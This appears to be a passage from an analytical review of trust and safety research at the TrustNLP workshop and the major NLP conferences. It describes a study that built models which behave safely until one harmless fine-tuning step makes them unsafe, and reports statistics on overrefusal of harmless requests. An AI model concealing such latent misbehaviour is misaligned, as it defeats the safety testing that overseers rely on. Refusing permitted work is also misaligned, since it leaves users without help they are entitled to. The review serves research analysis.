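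Varshney and colleagues studied negation for the 2025 workshop. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), published elsewhere later that year, tested models on question answering, dialogue and summarization, and found that they were much more likely to mistake a true statement for a hallucination when it contained a negation. Editing the models' stored knowledge reduced the errors only slightly. In studies that use one model to check another, the checker may therefore have trouble with the same sentences as the model it checks.

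### The limits of alignment

Passing a safety test does not guarantee that a model will stay safe after further training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved a strong version of this. They start with a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output the model must not give. A model is aligned in the static sense if it produces none of them. It is robust if this is still true after one training step on a given dataset:

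θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here θ is the model's weights, V is the new data, L is the error that training reduces, and α is the step size. The theorem holds for essentially any forbidden set and any new data, including harmless data. Static alignment does not imply robustness, and no amount of testing inputs and outputs can establish that a model is robust.

The reason is that different weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with 10 and 0.1, so no test of those outputs can distinguish the two versions. With an input of 1, both output 1. Suppose a training step then lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. The first pair becomes 0.99 and 0.99, giving an output of about 0.98. The second becomes 9.999 and 0, giving an output of 0. In larger networks,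 the proof similarly chooses among weights that give identical outputs to find ones that produce a forbidden output after one training step.

Bakman and colleagues then built such models. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at first and badly after one training step on 32 harmless examples. They measured safety as the share of responses that another model classed as safe. On one set of harmful requests, the altered Llama model's score dropped from 0.954 to 0.085, while the ordinary Llama model's score barely changed. The effect was much weaker when the new data were school mathematics problems, which left the score at 0.923, and it disappeared when the training step was ten times smaller.

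The researchers made these models fragile on purpose and do not claim that normal training often produces the same weakness. They also say that larger models can contain more hidden misbehaviour, a claim Gupta and colleagues repeat. The experiment behind this claim varied the size of a small add-on to a single model, so it supports the claim only indirectly. A developer can repeat the tests after every update, so the theorem matters more when other people retrain a model and still rely on the original results.

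Safety training can also cause overrefusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, typically because they resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced it to harmless wording in the training examples. If a model learns to refuse a request to create a fake customer testimonial video, it may also learn to refuse other requests just because they involve creating a video.

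Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 whose safety training others had removed and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They also included about 22,000 general examples of harmless requests with helpful answers, but the model then refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. It refused only 0.99% when they instead used 248 harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones.

With this improvement, the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals rose from 1.36% to 7.95% on one set, though it had been 85.71% before the safety training. In the results for this model, refusals of harmless requests also stayed above their original level, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought them below it. The model refused 21.11% of everyday requests, up from 5% before training. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss a polite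 evasion or misread a partial answer.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The systems under study changed most. Delphi and the film-review classifier chose from a few labels, while most of the later systems write text in response to open requests. The early concerns were that a model might treat a group unfairly or give the right answer for a bad reason. Concern about bias continued with the later systems, but the papers also address the danger that a model will help someone do harm, state falsehoods fluently, or be too cautious to be useful.

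The evidence also changed, partly because open-ended text has no set of correct answers to check it against. Bugaud used Google's Gemma 3 as the main judge, and Bakman and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard to judge safety and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge honesty. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o write their matched examples and then check that they were harmless. Using models this way lets researchers assess thousands of responses, but the judging model's errors become errors in the findings. Proofs and experiments on hidden states provide other kinds of evidence that early highlighting methods could not.

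Shortcuts were a problem throughout the period. In 2021 a classifier wrongly relied on the word "movie". In 2026 a probe may have wrongly relied on the source of a question, and a safety-trained model refused in response to innocent phrases. Few studies, early or late, used human participants. Idahl and colleagues proposed testing whether explanations help people but did not run the test, and five years later Bugaud called the lack of human checking the compliance study's most significant limitation.

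## Whether the wider NLP field changed in the same way

TrustNLP is much smaller than its host conferences. In 2025 the workshop published 38 papers, while ACL, EMNLP and NAACL together accepted about 4,200 for their main programmes. The workshop's change of subject could reflect a change in the whole field or just the interests of the people who submitted to it.

### The organizers' comparison with four conferences

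Gupta and colleagues collected main-track papers, which exclude workshop papers, from ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP between 2021 and 2026. They kept the 2,169 whose titles contained at least one of 30 keywords, such as "bias", "robustness", "jailbreak" or "hallucination". Claude Sonnet 5 sorted these into the six classes used for the workshop. For this comparison, they also used Sonnet's labels for the workshop papers, so that any quirks in its labelling would affect both groups. The main-track and workshop papers had a similar mix of subjects.

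This is decent evidence that TrustNLP isn't unusual within research on trust. But the keywords partly determine the result, because a list with more words for one subject finds more papers on it. The workshop's own papers did not have to contain these keywords. The title of the 2022 paper *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, for example, contains none of the 14 keywords that the study names.

The comparison also cannot show what share of all NLP research concerns safety, because it starts from papers about trust. It cannot show whether that share grew, either. Gupta and colleagues write that the workshop follows the conferences' average "each year", but their published figures pool all the years. The pooled mix might look the same whether the number of safety papers at ACL had tripled since 2021 or stayed level.

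### Counts from the larger conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) measured safety research as a share of the papers published at ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on NLP (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society. It covered 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was a side issue. Safety here means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Most work on social bias counts as ethics.

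By this measure, the share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The table shows the later years alongside the workshop's figures, including the recount that counts jailbreak papers as safety papers.

| Year | Safety at the ten conferences | TrustNLP, study's labels | TrustNLP, recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5% | 11% | 11% |
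| 2024 | 4.0% | 14% | 24% |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 8% | 24% |

Safety's share of papers at the workshop is not comparable with its share at the conferences, since nearly every workshop paper is about trust, but the timing of the increases is more informative. Safety's share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 both at the conferences and in the recount, whereas under the study's labels the workshop's large increase came in 2026. The recount rests on only five papers in 2024, so this agreement is modest support.

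About a third of Silva and Oduro's safety papers deal with interpretability, which Gupta and colleagues count as explainability. Without the group that contains them, safety papers still rise from about 0.2% of all papers to about 4.3%. A second model agreed closely with the first on which papers to keep for the second pass (kappa 0.89), but less closely on which of those to confirm (0.46).

The NLP conferences supplied only 21% of the papers, and Silva and Oduro do not give yearly safety shares for them alone. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. It reviews nearly 300 papers from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". Papers that studied only English outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Main-track papers at the three NLP conferences increased only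 1.8 times over those years, which probably doesn't explain the change. The search was crude, though, and 28% of the matches were false positives.

Any such count also depends heavily on the definition of safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers with keywords and a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. From the ACL Anthology they kept 2,156 of 52,604 (about 4%). Silva and Oduro compared the two studies on 4,317 papers that appear in both. Silva and Oduro had classed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They had put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. The disagreement over the workshop's jailbreak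 papers is a smaller example of the same problem.

### Whether topics follow model releases

Gupta and colleagues argue that the workshop's subjects follow major events in AI. Their strongest example is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. The workshop had no papers on robustness, truthfulness or privacy in 2022, but had six on each in 2023. In their abstract they go further and write that the first chat models "activated all trust dimensions simultaneously". Explainability is an exception, since the number of papers on it fell from four to two.

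The proceedings also grew from 8 papers to 28 that year, and a larger volume will cover more subjects by chance. A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Robustness made up 21% of the 2023 papers. If it had been equally common before, the chance of finding no robustness paper among the 16 papers of 2021 and 2022 would have been about 2%:

(1 − 6/28)¹⁶ ≈ 0.02

The same figure applies to truthfulness. For privacy, which had one early paper, the chance of finding one or none is about 11%, so its rise could easily be due to chance, given the small number of papers in the early years.

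The topics of the 2023 papers are harder to reconcile with the claim. Only one of the 28 titles names ChatGPT. The robustness papers include attacks on Chinese and Tibetan text and a defence for BERT, and the privacy papers cover topics such as replacing names in documents and finding personal data in training text. Researchers could have written nearly all of these without ChatGPT. The truthfulness papers fit the claim better, since they include one on whether evaluations of ChatGPT can be trusted and one on estimating an LLM's confidence. ChatGPT's release may have brought more people to the workshop without changing what most of them studied.

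Gupta and colleagues conclude that research follows each event with "a stable multi-month research lag", but the workshop meets only once a year, so its proceedings cannot show whether that lag is three months or nine. Companies also released important models every year, so every change in the proceedings follows some release, whether or not that release caused it. The organizers acknowledge that they found these patterns in retrospect. A proper test would be to predict the next edition's subjects before the papers arrive.

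The study offers two explanations for the return of explainability in 2026. One passage links the interest in mechanistic interpretability to the rise of agents and of systems that handle images and sound. The next attributes it to new methods that let researchers revisit old questions. If the methods were responsible, this large change did not need a product release.

There may also have been a more local cause. ACL's organizers made explainability the special theme of the 2026 conference in their call for papers, *Main Conference*. TrustNLP met at ACL that year, so authors who had written with the theme in mind had a second place to send their work.

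The wider field probably did not have a similar dip and return. Silva and Oduro's percentages imply that safety papers on interpreting and understanding models rose from about 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, when TrustNLP published two explainability papers. Their count leaves out the older methods for explaining single decisions, which may well have declined. But the newer research was already growing quickly elsewhere, and the workshop was probably catching up with it.

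### What researchers believed and what conferences asked for

Some NLP researchers worried about catastrophic risk before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of people who had written at least two recent papers for ACL conferences. Among those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. And 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey deliberately left undefined, should be a significant priority for the field.

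The sample was small and skewed. It had 327 respondents, about 5% of those eligible, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL's members. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. The 36% may also understate how many were seriously worried, because some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with milder wording. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than respondents overall, which counts against the idea that different groups of people worry about catastrophe and discrimination.

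Conferences later listed safety as a separate topic. EMNLP's 2025 call for papers put "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" first among its topics, apart from "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness". The call included the topic by February 2025, when LINGUIST List published the call as *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*. ACL also listed the topic for 2026.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system, appears to have changed more slowly. It requires authors to choose a subject area so that it can match papers with reviewers. In late November 2026, its general call still listed areas for ethics, bias and fairness, interpretability, and LLM agents, but none for safety or alignment. An author with a jailbreak paper would have to choose one of the other areas. The forms for particular conferences may offer more choices, so the general call is weak evidence of how the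 system handles such papers in practice.

### Three explanations of the change

One explanation is that NLP researchers took up the concerns of the AI safety community, although most of the new safety papers do not deal with catastrophe. Many NLP researchers already thought catastrophe plausible in 2022. Safety's share of papers at the large conferences then grew about thirteenfold in five years, and both EMNLP and ACL made it a named topic. TrustNLP's organizers added "safe" to their aims in 2023, and research on jailbreaks followed.

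Another possibility is that researchers extended older concerns to new systems and changed the name. Yong and colleagues count bias, hallucination and privacy as parts of safety, and NLP researchers had studied bias and privacy for years before calling them safety issues. The altered inputs that fooled earlier classifiers were a clear precursor to jailbreaks. *NLP for Social Good* (2025), a survey of research with social aims in the ACL Anthology from 2019 to 2024, likewise describes a shift towards fairness, reducing bias and the ethics of LLMs.

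However, the number of ethics papers at the ten conferences rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share held steady. If the new label had simply replaced the old one, ethics research should have shrunk as safety research grew. Silva and Oduro, who argue that safety research neglects harm to Black people, also checked the wording of each abstract separately from the class assigned to the paper. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety, so work on racial bias kept its old label. Work on robustness and reliability may have changed its label more often, but the study gives no yearly figures for that class.

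Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers together. Among 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people in the same category, which Roytburg and Miller take as proof of a deep divide. Their study is close to a test of whether safety is mostly an older concern under a new name, because if it were, the same people should be writing both kinds of paper.

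Some of their other figures suggest a shallower divide. They classed 51% of these authors as mixed, because their papers matched keywords for both safety and ethics. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. But pairs of ethics authors were connected even less often, at 15.0%. The two communities are partly separate, but many researchers have worked in both.

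The third explanation is that research followed the products. Hallucination and jailbreaks became pressing once companies gave the public access to systems that write freely on request. At the ten conferences, papers on red-teaming, training for alignment and safeguards multiplied as chat models spread. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. The number of such papers barely changed, from about six to about eight, so nearly all the growth was in other kinds of work. In the 2022 survey, 74% of NLP researchers already agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction.

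This explanation best fits the growth of work on hallucination and jailbreaks, which make up much of what is new at TrustNLP since 2023. It fits the attack and privacy papers of 2023, and the return of explainability, less well. Fairness fits the idea that researchers extended older concerns to new systems, since they studied it before and after the chat models arrived. The case that researchers adopted the safety community's concerns wholesale is weaker, and its strength depends on which concerns one means.

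### Present harms and loss of control

TrustNLP's papers are almost entirely about harms from systems already in use, which can treat groups unfairly, reveal private data, state falsehoods or help with a crime, rather than about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The work by Bakman and colleagues on hidden misalignment comes closest to addressing loss of control, but the models they altered were not trying to escape anyone's control.

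The large conferences look much the same. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, 28 (1.3%) dealt mainly with one of four topics: scheming and deception (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), controlling models that may be untrustworthy (2), and biological risk (1).

This figure is a low estimate of the research that might help. Another 113 papers concerned scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Adding these and the 37 on agent foundations brings the total to 178, or about 8%. Some papers on interpretability and alignment training could also help against loss of control, even if that was not their purpose. Silva and Oduro did not count workshops, preprints or company reports, so research on these dangers may be more common outside the main conferences than within them.
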